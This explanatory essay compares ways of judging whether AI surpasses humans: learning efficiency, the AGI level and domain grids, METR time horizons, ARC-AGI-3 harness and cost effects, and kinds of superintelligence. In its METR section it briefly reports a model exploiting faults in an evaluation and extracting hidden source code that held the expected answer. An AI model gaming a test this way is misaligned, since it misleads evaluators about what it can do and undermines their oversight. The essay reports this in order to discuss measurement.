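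In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence, discussed why people learn so quickly. He said evolution might explain why people are so good at seeing and moving, since their ancestors did both for hundreds of millions of years, but it can't have prepared anyone for mathematics or programming. If people still learn those from little practice, they probably have a better method of learning than AI systems do.

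The same reasoning can favour AI models, because a model may have picked up a method of learning from its training along with its knowledge, and that method would count as the model's own intelligence too. Chollet's formula also penalises well-read systems less than Bach does, because its measure of priors includes only information relevant to the task. Having read every encyclopaedia lowers a model's score by almost nothing if encyclopaedias don't help with the game, and the designers of ARC-AGI-3 left out words, numbers and cultural symbols so that such knowledge wouldn't help. Training on thousands of similar games would lower the score a lot. So whether Astra is a fast learner in Chollet's sense depends less on how much it has read than on whether its training included games like these, which only OpenAI knows.

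Some researchers are trying to improve sample efficiency directly, so that a system needs fewer examples to learn. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Mithil Vakde describes a small model that trained only on the test's own puzzles, for an hour and a half on a single graphics card, and solved 44% of ARC-AGI-1's public tasks. Vahdati and colleagues describe an even smaller system, CompressARC, that solved 20–34% with 76,000 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while a large language model has hundreds of billions. These systems learned from far less data than any child does, but they can only solve grid puzzles, and Vakde's scored only 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Bach asks for a system that learns from as little data as these do and has Astra's range, and so far there isn't one.

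### Learning that lasts

Continual learning means keeping what one learns during use and building on it over weeks or years. People learn this way, so someone who has worked out a game on Monday is better at it on Friday. Most AI models don't, because their parameters stay fixed once training ends. During a session, a model can use whatever is in its context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. When the session ends, it keeps only what its surrounding software has saved.

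Chollet's formula doesn't measure whether a learner retains what it has learned. To keep the mathematics simple, he assumes that a learner starts each task afresh, although he notes that the definition could be extended to lifelong learning. Under the formula as written, someone who learned very well each day but forgot everything overnight could still get a top score.

Patel argued in a June 2025 essay, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, that this forgetfulness was the main obstacle to AI doing people's jobs. He wrote that employees are valuable largely because they build up context, examine their failures and make small improvements as they work. A model may become a useful co-writer halfway through an essay, once it has learned what the author likes, but it loses what it learned when the session ends. Patel compared the usual remedy, writing better instructions, to teaching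 the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and leaving notes for the next, which would never teach anyone to play.

Sutskever argued in his interview that if AGI means a system that can already do every job, then a human isn't an AGI, since any one person lacks most of the necessary knowledge and learns it when needed. He imagined a superintelligence arriving as something like a very bright, eager fifteen-year-old that knows little and then learns one occupation after another. He also compared current models to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours, and said that a student who did nearly as well after only 100 hours would probably have the better career.

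By 2026, written notes were working better than the saxophone comparison suggests. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition system that learns each game entirely through written notes. It tests a guess about the rules with a few moves, then records confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable code in files. The files outlast the context window, and the system's parameters never change in response to the games it is tested on. It scored 75.56% on the public ranking for ARC-AGI-3.

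Whether such notes count as learning depends partly on what counts as part of the learner. In Chollet's formal set-up, a learner has an internal state that changes with feedback, and that state could be stored in a file instead of a neural network. A scientist with a good laboratory notebook has learned something, even if she has to look up the details. If the notes belong to the system and improve its later performance, it seems fair to say that the system has learned.

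But notes can hold only what someone can put into words. ARC-AGI-3 is close to the best case for notes, because the rules of a simple game fit in a few lines. A few lines can't convey the right way to blow into a saxophone, or a sense of which of a client's complaints are serious. Even in these games, notes lose useful information. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 scored about three times as high when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. With these settings, it completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level under the official set-up.

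A model can also learn by changing its parameters during use, as test-time training did for single puzzles in 2024. Doing this for months is difficult because a network that trains on new material tends to lose some of what it learned earlier.

ARC-AGI-3 measures retention over very short periods, whereas Patel's claim is about months. The median human attempt at a game lasted 7.4 minutes, and the full competition run Frieder describes took nine hours. To test Patel's claim, an employer could give a model and a new recruit the same job and record each one's mistakes every week. If the recruit's mistakes halved by the third month while the model's stayed level, the recruit would be the better learner, even if the model made fewer mistakes on the first day.

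## Breadth of skill and paid work as the measure

An employer comparing a model with a new recruit would care about more than how quickly each learns. An office worker also has to write clearly, read a chart, remember what a client said in March and notice when a colleague is annoyed. Someone brilliant at all but one of these might still be hard to employ. Many researchers conclude that whether AI is smarter than humans should depend on how much of the range of human skills, or of human jobs, it covers, rather than on any single ability.

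### The Levels of AGI grid

One way to measure coverage is Morris and colleagues' grid of performance and generality, from Google DeepMind. These are its levels, with examples.

| Level | Performance required | A narrow system at this level | General systems at this level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better | SHRDLU, a 1970 program that moved toy blocks on request | Chatbots such as ChatGPT |
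| Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Smart speakers | None by 2024 |
| Expert | 90th percentile | Grammar checkers | None by 2024 |
| Virtuoso | 99th percentile | AlphaGo | None by 2024 |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None by 2024 |

A general system has to handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, and learning new skills is one of them. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a "broad" column between narrow and general, for systems that handle diverse tasks in several fields.

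To reach a level in the general column, a system must reach the percentile for that level on "most" tasks, which can give odd results. Suppose the list has 100 tasks and "most" means more than half. A system at the 51st percentile on 51 tasks and hopeless at the other 49 would be rated Competent, while a system at the 99th percentile on 50 tasks and the 49th on the rest would not.

Morris and colleagues also left the list of tasks for others to write. Without such a list, it is hard to check a verdict like the one the consultancy Forrester published in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* after OpenAI released Astra in September 2026.

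### Ten domains at 10% each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range and quality of its thinking. It lists ten domains, each worth 10% of the total score. The domains come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together across people. Most major IQ tests now follow this theory.

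| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities around a fixed appointment | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse it | 2% | 4% |
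| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | Find the path through a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing and speech | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

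People can grade a system by hand, but their totals may differ. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores for only these two models. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) argues that ordinary research and engineering will close most of the remaining gaps. Khoja, who also worked on the definition, gives a 50% chance that a system will score at least 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

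The scale stops at the level of an educated adult. GPT-5 already had the full 10% for mathematics in 2025, so a later model that solved problems no mathematician could solve would get the same score. As with ARC-AGI-3, a top score would not show how far ahead of people a system was.

### How an average hides a zero

Hendrycks and colleagues simply add up the domain scores, and they warn that the total can mislead. A system could score 90% while having no long-term memory at all, which would leave it with a form of amnesia. Three common ways of combining scores treat such a system very differently:

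- The arithmetic mean adds the ten scores and divides by ten: (9 × 100% + 0%) / 10 = 90%.
- The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. Anything multiplied by zero is zero, so the result is 0%.
- The minimum rule takes the score in the weakest domain, which is also 0%.

| System | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% in nine domains, 0% in memory storage | 90% | 0% | 0% |
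| 100% in nine domains, 10% in memory storage | 91% | 79% | 10% |
| 60% in all ten domains | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The geometric mean drops sharply if a model has no memory at all, but much less if its memory is merely very poor. Small differences in a score near zero can therefore change the result a lot. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%, compared with an arithmetic mean of 58% (one point above the published total). The exact geometric mean is zero because GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, but the paper replaced that zero with about a millionth of full marks. Replacing it with 1% of full marks would have given GPT-5 about 39%.

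Fourati's preferred measure averages the results of a range of rules, from lenient to strict, and gives GPT-5 a score of 24%. He points out that this is close to its score on ARC-AGI-2. That is weak support for the measure, because the best scores on that test rose above 80% within months and the test covers only one kind of reasoning. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) is stricter and requires a system to pass a threshold in every family of abilities, so strength in one family can't make up for failure in another.

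Whether to judge a system by its average score across abilities or by its lowest depends on whether one ability can substitute for another. Henry Molaison, who lost the ability to form lasting memories after brain surgery in 1953, still scored above average on IQ tests but needed care for the rest of his life. AI developers partly make up for missing memory by giving a model a very large context window, so that it can reread everything relevant. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "contortions" and argue that this one takes a lot of computation and fails on work that builds up over weeks. The average is a reasonable summary for a translator who needs only the document in front of them, but the minimum is a better one for a personal assistant.

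### A profile instead of a single score

Google DeepMind's later proposal, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), does not combine the scores, so it needs no rule for combining them. It divides thinking into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these.

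An evaluator would give an AI system many private tasks for each faculty, and an independent party would check the tasks and results. A large, representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school would do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. For each faculty, the evaluator would report the percentage of those adults that the system outperforms.

According to Burnell and colleagues, a system below the median person in even one faculty would probably struggle with some real tasks. One above the median in all ten would match at least half the sample across the whole list. They add that even a system at the 99th percentile in every faculty would need further scrutiny, because no practical sample includes the full range of human ability.

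All the profiles in the paper are hypothetical. According to the paper, existing tests in March 2026 had large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, so its method of measurement was still a plan. The paper also notes that AI systems already have abilities people lack, such as sensing distance with lasers, which are missing from its list because the list is drawn from human psychology.

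### Most economically valuable work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI without reference to psychology, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Franzen (2026) quotes this definition in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, a report on Astra's release, and Scientific American connects it to OpenAI's contract with Microsoft.

Jobs are an attractive test of AI capability because employers, rather than theorists, decide which skills are needed, and wages give a rough idea of how much each skill is worth. A job also combines many abilities, so it would soon become clear if a system had no memory.

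But "most" is ambiguous here too. In an economy of 60 carers who earn £20,000 each and 40 programmers who earn £100,000 each, the programmers are 40% of the workers but earn 77% of the wages. An AI that outperforms people only at programming would therefore meet OpenAI's definition if "most" is measured by pay, but not by number of workers.

The date of the list of jobs also matters. Most people in 1800 worked on the land, and machines now do most of what they did. Machines have long outperformed people at most of the paid work of 1800, although few of those machines are autonomous. People moved into other jobs, so a list updated to match the economy will keep filling with work that people still do better or more cheaply than machines.

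Researchers can test AI systems more directly by giving them samples of the work. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) collects Astra's results, including 41.4% on AutomationBench and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, two tests of professional work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs, Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. These figures show progress, but without human scores on the same tasks they can't show whether Astra outperforms people.

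### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, compares models with people by the length of the tasks the models can complete. Length here is the time a skilled person needs, however quickly the AI works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which it should succeed half the time.

METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of the tasks. It takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. Each model then tries every task about six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

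p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h/t)))

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β measures how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and p is one half.

GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Those figures imply a β of about 0.565. The curve predicts that GPT-5 would succeed on 89% of ten-minute tasks and 26% of eight-hour ones.

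A 50% success rate on tasks of a given length can include some tasks that a model reliably completes and others that it reliably fails. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The model would be much more useful to an employer who could tell these groups apart in advance.

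METR can no longer measure the best models well. Its January 2026 collection had 228 tasks, and only 31 of them took people eight hours or more. When a model solves nearly every task, there are too few failures to show where its limit is. Since May, METR has warned that figures above 16 hours are unreliable.

Cheating adds to the difficulty. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model sometimes exploited faults in the test, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted these attempts.

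*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, again describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR added longer tasks, and that leading models can now finish work that takes a person about a week. The horizon has been doubling every 3.6 months, or tenfold a year. The same models still fall short of people on work that depends on judgement and has no checkable answer.

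An AI with a time horizon of a week can't necessarily do a professional's job for a week, because METR's tasks are mostly about software and have clear instructions and automatic scoring. The people whose times served as the human baseline knew as little about each project as a new freelancer would, so an experienced employee would often be faster. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

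For some other fields, METR has only a model's overall score on a benchmark. In those cases, *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) assumes that β is about 0.6 and finds the time horizon that would produce that score. The estimate can be badly wrong when the horizon is far from the length of a typical task on the benchmark.

### Lists, weights and labour markets

Goldfeder and colleagues' objection that no checklist of skills can be complete applies to all these lists. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory abilities from the psychologists' model. They did so deliberately, to measure the mind and not the body. *a bad definition of agi* describes a hairdresser who gives a customer exactly the haircut they asked for and then tells them it looks awful. Such a person lacks something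 important that is harder to name, let alone list.

An incomplete list of abilities can still show that an AI doesn't match the breadth of human intelligence. If the AI is much worse than people at remembering, for example, it falls short whatever else belongs on the list. A perfect score is much weaker evidence that an AI does match that breadth, because the list may leave out an important ability that the AI lacks.

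The weights in the ten-domain score are value judgements. The quality of a system's voice counts for 3% of the total, while planning and moving a mouse quickly count for 1% each. Raising memory storage to 30%, with the other nine domains sharing the rest equally, would cut GPT-5's score from 57% to 44%, and leaving memory storage out would raise it to 63%. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable and recommend publishing the whole profile. That is good advice for researchers, but anyone deciding whether a system has crossed a capability threshold still needs a rule for turning the profile into a yes or no.

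Employment figures are also an unreliable measure of AI capability because they depend on laws and demand. If the law requires a licensed pharmacist to approve every prescription, pharmacists keep their jobs even when a machine makes fewer mistakes. Workers can also lose their jobs because demand for a product collapses, without any machine having become more capable. Hendrycks and colleagues add that a product such as the iPhone can make billions without being intelligent.

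Job statistics reflect too much besides ability, so an alternative is to compare people and AI on the same pieces of work, regardless of who gets hired. OpenAI's definition allows this because it requires AI to outperform people, not to replace them. But tasks that researchers can set and score fairly usually leave out things that make the job hard, such as missing information, awkward colleagues and changing goals. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when it was scored automatically. Work samples therefore miss some of the ability that jobs require.

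### The claim that AGI came in 2023

Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, co-author of a standard AI textbook, think most of these tests are too demanding. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), they argue that the leading language models of that year were already general. Earlier AI systems each did one job, while these models could discuss almost any topic in many languages and learn a new task from a few examples in the conversation. They compare the models to ENIAC, the computer completed in 1945, which people now recognise as the first general-purpose electronic computer even though modern ones are far better.

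On the ten-domain profile, GPT-4 was far from AGI in 2023, scoring zero in four domains and full marks in none. But Morris and colleagues class chatbots of that period as "Emerging AGI", and so accept much of Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's point. Both groups agree that the models were broad and often unskilled, and differ mainly over whether breadth alone is enough to call them AGI.

Others want far more than breadth. Todd objects in *Do we already have AGI?* that models were still weaker than human experts at especially important skills, such as novel research and leading a company. The proofs of 2026 have weakened the first example, but leading a company depends on the kind of judgement that METR still finds lacking in models. Gary Marcus, who co-wrote the ten-domain definition, has also proposed ten difficult tasks with Miles Brundage. According to the AGI Society, the pair would treat success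 at eight as strong evidence of generality. Forrester complains that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's position is reasonable if "general" refers only to the range of tasks a system can attempt. It doesn't support the claim that AI was smarter than humans in 2023, because being smarter also depends on how well a system does each task, and an educated adult would have beaten GPT-4 at many of the tasks it could attempt.

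## Which humans, with what tools and at what cost

Comparing the same AI system with someone other than the educated adult can reverse the verdict on whether it is smarter than humans. Improving the system's memory or counting what it costs to run can also reverse the verdict. ARC-AGI-3, the set of video games without instructions, shows all three effects because its makers and the AI companies have published results under several sets of conditions.

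### The median player and the second-best player

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, an AI model had to match the second-best human player on each level to get full marks. In April the ARC Prize Foundation changed the baseline to the median player among those who completed the level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the old baseline depended partly on luck. On at least one level, players had to make an early choice without knowing which option led to the shortest solution, so anyone who guessed right set a standard that careful reasoning couldn't reliably meet.

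Suppose ten people try a level. Seven finish it, in 90, 110, 150, 200, 260, 320 and 400 moves, and the other three don't finish. An AI finishes it in 160 moves. The test's formula squares the ratio of human moves to AI moves and now caps the result at 115%.

| Human comparison | Moves | AI's score | Is the AI ahead? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best player | 90 | 32% | No |
| Second-best player | 110 | 47% | No |
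| Median of those who finished | 200 | 115% | Yes |
| Median of all ten | 290 | 115% | Yes |

The new rules raised scores by only about half a percentage point, because models were still failing most levels and a failed level scores zero whichever player sets the baseline. The choice of baseline matters far more for a model like GPT-6 Astra, which finishes nearly every level when it can keep its earlier reasoning. Astra needed about half as many moves as the median player, but that doesn't show it would beat the best player. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) points out that the foundation republished fifteen of the games on the day the rules changed, so comparing scores from before and after is also risky.

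It is hard to find out how well people do on this test. ARC Prize describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two people finished each one. Its table for the 25 public games lists 342 attempts, and players finished the game in 145 of them, or 42%. Everyone who tried the easiest game finished it, but only 2 of the 14 people who tried the hardest did. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, wrote that humans reliably score above 90%. OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average tester scored 48%. OpenAI's low estimate suited its argument, but it fits the completion rate much better than Alberto's figure does.

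A score of 100% therefore requires matching the median finisher throughout, which most testers did not do. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games under favourable settings. That was 62 points below the official human score of 100%, but only about ten points below OpenAI's estimate for the average tester.

"Human" can also refer to different groups on different tests. *VISTA* (2026) compares an AI system with people on three tests. The ARC-AGI-3 testers were members of the public who had at most 30 minutes per game, so some might have finished with more time. The human figure for another collection of games is the median of 106 people recruited online, and the figure for a set of visual puzzles comes from 16 adults with university degrees.

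None of the three groups was chosen for its expertise. Professional puzzle-game designers would probably need fewer moves than the ARC-AGI-3 testers, so Astra's lead over the designers might be much smaller. Unselected beginners are a sensible comparison for a test of how quickly people and machines adapt to something new, but tests of expert work, such as reading X-rays, have to compare machines with experts.

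### Any one person or everyone together

Even the best individual is a much lower standard than humanity as a whole, and writers on AI risk disagree about which of the two a superintelligence has to beat. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that surpasses the cleverest person, and many writers still use "superintelligence" to mean something similar. Others reserve the word for AI that could outthink all of humanity together.

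An advantage of the individual standard is that researchers could, in principle, test it one task at a time by comparing the machine with the best person at each task. The argument for the collective standard is that people achieve very little alone. A machine might beat every aircraft engineer at that engineer's own speciality and still take longer to design an airliner than a company that employs ten thousand of them.

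A realistic comparison between AI and humanity should count only the human effort that people can coordinate, because most people are busy with something else, and those who work on the same problem often disagree or keep secrets. Similarly, it makes sense to count a thousand copies of a model as one system if they can divide up a job and share their results, but as separate systems if they can't cooperate.

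Open problems in mathematics come closest to testing AI against all of humanity. Mathematicians had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis since 1859, so Claude and Alpöge's proof outdid everyone who had attempted it, although the pair could draw on everything those people had published. ARC-AGI-3 compares a model with a typical member of the public. Two of the most striking AI results of 2026 therefore use human baselines near opposite extremes. Neither shows that AI surpasses humanity in general, because each covers only one kind of task.

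Some people now call a system superintelligent if it is better than most humans at a few tasks, a definition that includes pocket calculators. One proposal is to accept this looser usage and adopt a clumsier term, such as "overwhelming superintelligence", for AI that outmatches humanity as a whole. Few people would use such a term casually, so it might keep its meaning.

### What a harness does

A language model only takes in text and produces text, so it needs other software, called a harness, to play a game. In ARC-AGI-3 the harness sends the model a description of the screen, reads the model's reply, makes the chosen move and sends back the new screen. It also has to limit how much of the game so far it sends, because the record of a long game doesn't fit in the model's context window.

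That decision explains much of GPT-5.6 Sol's low score. In July OpenAI examined the official harness and found two problems. The harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after each move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again every turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, so Sol gradually lost access to its earlier moves too.

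OpenAI then ran Sol with two settings that it already uses in its own products. One keeps the private reasoning from turn to turn. The other, called compaction, summarises a long history, which the official harness would have cut off. With both settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's new score with the 30.2% scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The comparison is unreliable because the two scores seem to come from different games and different harnesses. Opus 5's score is in the foundation's official table, where Sol has 7.8%. Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, so those games were evidently easier for it than the games used for the table.

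Since September the foundation has tested models with two harnesses. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the standard harness carries forward only the notes that a model keeps. The other, the "provider adapter", uses the model provider's own features to preserve the model's reasoning and compact long conversations.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
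| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The GPT-6 Astra figures date from September, and Faisal reported most of the others in December. The 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, a table that doesn't name the harness. That figure is almost certainly an adapter score, because the table's figures for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon match their adapter scores.

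The choice of harness changes which company's model is ahead. With the standard harness, Anthropic's model beats OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points. With the adapters, OpenAI's model leads by two points, and Google's, which was far behind, nearly matches Anthropic's.

For GPT-6 Astra, keeping its reasoning mattered more than a high reasoning-effort setting. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than with the standard harness at maximum effort.

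TNW also admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, even though Sol used the standard harness. The fair comparison is 7.8% with 62.7%, still an eightfold rise in two months.

### A common harness or each company's own

ARC Prize argues for testing every model with the same minimal software, because otherwise a difference in scores might come from the software. This standard harness supplies all the information needed to solve each game and lets the model choose what to write down. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to succeed under those conditions.

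There is a stronger reason for excluding software written specially for the test. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes a trial with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 used a hand-crafted harness. The model scored 97.1% on a game the harness suited and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The harness contained its designers' understanding of the first game, so the high score was partly due to their work.

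OpenAI objects that a generic harness tests models under conditions nobody uses. The company trains its models to build on their earlier reasoning, and ChatGPT preserves that reasoning. A harness that discards it may therefore disadvantage the companies whose models depend on it most, even though every model is tested the same way.

Chollet largely accepted this in reply to OpenAI's July results, according to The Decoder. He would still ban harnesses that are built for the test or contain knowledge of its format. He would allow general-purpose settings that any developer can use, even if they differ between companies, as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported. The foundation now publishes both scores.

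The adapter seems the better choice for comparing AI with people. Human testers could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, so a harness that erases a model's reasoning puts it at a disadvantage they didn't have. Extra tools can instead give the model an advantage, as in the trial where Astra could write its own programs, because the human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad. ARC Prize treats that result as the combined performance of the model and its tools. The standard harness has the advantage of being identical for all models when ranking them against one another, although scores then depend on skill at taking notes as well as skill at learning games.

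### The price of a game

Astra's best run with the standard harness cost $26,098, and its best run with the adapter cost $18,817. According to *Schema* (2026), the foundation uses a set of 55 games for these tests. If each run covered every game once, the cost per game was about $475 with the standard harness and $342 with the adapter.

The foundation paid its human testers $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. They attempted about nine games per session, so an attempt cost $12.78 before bonuses. Astra was therefore between 27 and 37 times as expensive per attempt. (An earlier ARC Prize page gives the basic payment as about $130, which would raise the human figure by roughly an eighth.)

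Cost per attempt understates what humans cost per finished game, because most of their attempts on the public games failed. If the 42% completion rate from those games applied here, a finished game would cost about $30 in session fees and $5 in bonus. Astra with the adapter finished nearly every game, so its cost per finished game stays close to $342.

| Human cost counted | Human | Astra with the adapter | Ratio |
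| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pay per game attempted | $12.78 | $342 | 27 |
| Pay per game finished | About $35 | About $342 | 10 |
| Electricity equivalent of the brain's energy, per attempt | 0.067 cents | $342 | About 500,000 |

The last row uses ARC Prize's estimate that a brain runs on about 20 watts, or 0.6 cents' worth of electricity over 90 minutes. ARC Prize considers this more comparable to the price of running an AI, but that price also covers computer chips, buildings and the company's margin. Nobody can hire a person for the price of their brain's electricity, so pay is the better comparison for anyone deciding whether to use a person or an AI. The figures for both leave out the cost of schooling the person and training the model.

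In September, Astra played better than the median person but fell short of the standard of human-level ability at human cost. That could change quickly. Alberto put the cost of GPT-5.6 Sol's full test in July at close to $20,000, and the model scored 7.8%. Two months later, Astra scored 99.9% at a slightly lower cost, partly because of the change of harness.

Reducing a model's reasoning effort can also raise the total cost. With the standard harness, Astra cost $49,791 with no reasoning effort and scored 35.2%, while maximum effort cost about half as much and nearly doubled the score. The likely reason is that each move costs money and a model that thinks before it moves wastes fewer of them.

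### Ten thousand agents and one mathematician

When the AI is a team of agents, their number and speed make the comparison even harder. According to Live Science, about 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours on OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution. That is 880,000 hours of work, which would take a mathematician working 2,000 hours a year 440 years.

The 10,000 agents easily beat one mathematician working for the same 88 hours. The result is much less obvious if they compete against 440 mathematicians working for a year, which makes the total hours equal. Even equal hours are only a rough match, since an agent can read a paper in seconds and many agents may have explored the same dead ends. A victory over one person is poor evidence that any one agent is the better mathematician, but it is good evidence of what AI can achieve with its developers' resources, because no university could hire 10,000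 mathematicians for four days and get them to work together.

Bostrom's 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, separates three ways in which a machine might surpass people:

- A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A mind running 10,000 times as fast as a person's could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing mind or organisation. It does best on problems that divide into parts.
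- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Bostrom compares the gap to the one between humans and other animals. Extra time would not help a chimpanzee follow a proof in geometry.

The Navier–Stokes team's advantage was at least partly collective. AI's lead over champion debaters came mainly from speed and volume, since limits on both erased it. Astra's lead in ARC-AGI-3 is harder to explain by speed or volume. Only moves count, so speed helps a player only if it uses the extra time to think. Astra did nearly as well with its reasoning effort set to "none", which suggests that its score didn't depend mainly on long deliberation. Its lead may reflect a small advantage in quality, though only in simple games.

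### Better equipment or a new kind of thought

Some critics of the word "superintelligence" argue that AI's advantages all come from its equipment. Computers process information faster than brains, store more of it, never tire and can copy knowledge to one another. On this view, AI does the same kinds of thinking as people do, but with better resources, and nobody has shown that a fundamentally different kind exists. The critics add that an expert can explain anything to a motivated learner who has enough time, and that there would be no reason to call an AI's answer intelligent if it could never be explained to people.

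The first part of this argument describes most of the evidence from 2026 well. The second part depends heavily on "enough time". The Riemann hypothesis proof is 250,000 pages long, so someone who carefully read ten pages a day, 250 days a year, would need a century to finish it. Every step might be understandable, but no single person might ever understand the whole proof unless someone finds a shorter version. The computer checks on the proof also show that people can know an answer is right without being able to explain it.

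The main reply to the critics is that the distinction doesn't affect results. A company can lose its customers to a faster competitor whether or not that competitor thinks in a new way. Bostrom also argued that each of the three forms could eventually develop the technology to create the other two, so the differences between them might not last.

The distinction helps predict results. More copies help when work can be divided, and more speed helps when thinking is what takes the time. Neither does much to shorten a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years. An AI whose advantage was the quality of its thinking might design a trial that needed only one year, which 10,000 faster copies of an ordinary researcher might never think of.

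### What a comparison has to report

A claim that AI has beaten people at something is hard to interpret unless it comes with the following details:

- who the people were, how the researchers chose them, and how much experience they had
- whether the human figure is a median, an average or a best result, and whether it includes those who failed
- the tasks used, including their version and whether they were public
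- the exact model, harness and settings, and the tools, notes and time each side had
- how many copies of the AI ran, for how long, and how many attempts they made
- what each side cost, per attempt and per success

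## Whether the three abilities rise together

If winning debates, solving new problems and learning quickly all improve together, the choice of definition affects only when AI counts as smarter than humans. Someone who judges by learning might reach that conclusion a year later than someone who judges by debate, but they would end up agreeing. If the abilities don't improve together, a system could pass one test and fail another for decades, and the two people would keep disagreeing.

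### The general factor in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. He attributed this to a single underlying quantity, g, for general intelligence. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, by David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute, notes that researchers have since found the same correlation across many tests, populations and cultures.

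To measure how strong the pattern is, researchers look for the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between people. If K tests all correlate with one another at r, this general factor explains a share of the variation equal to

[1 + (K − 1) × r] / K

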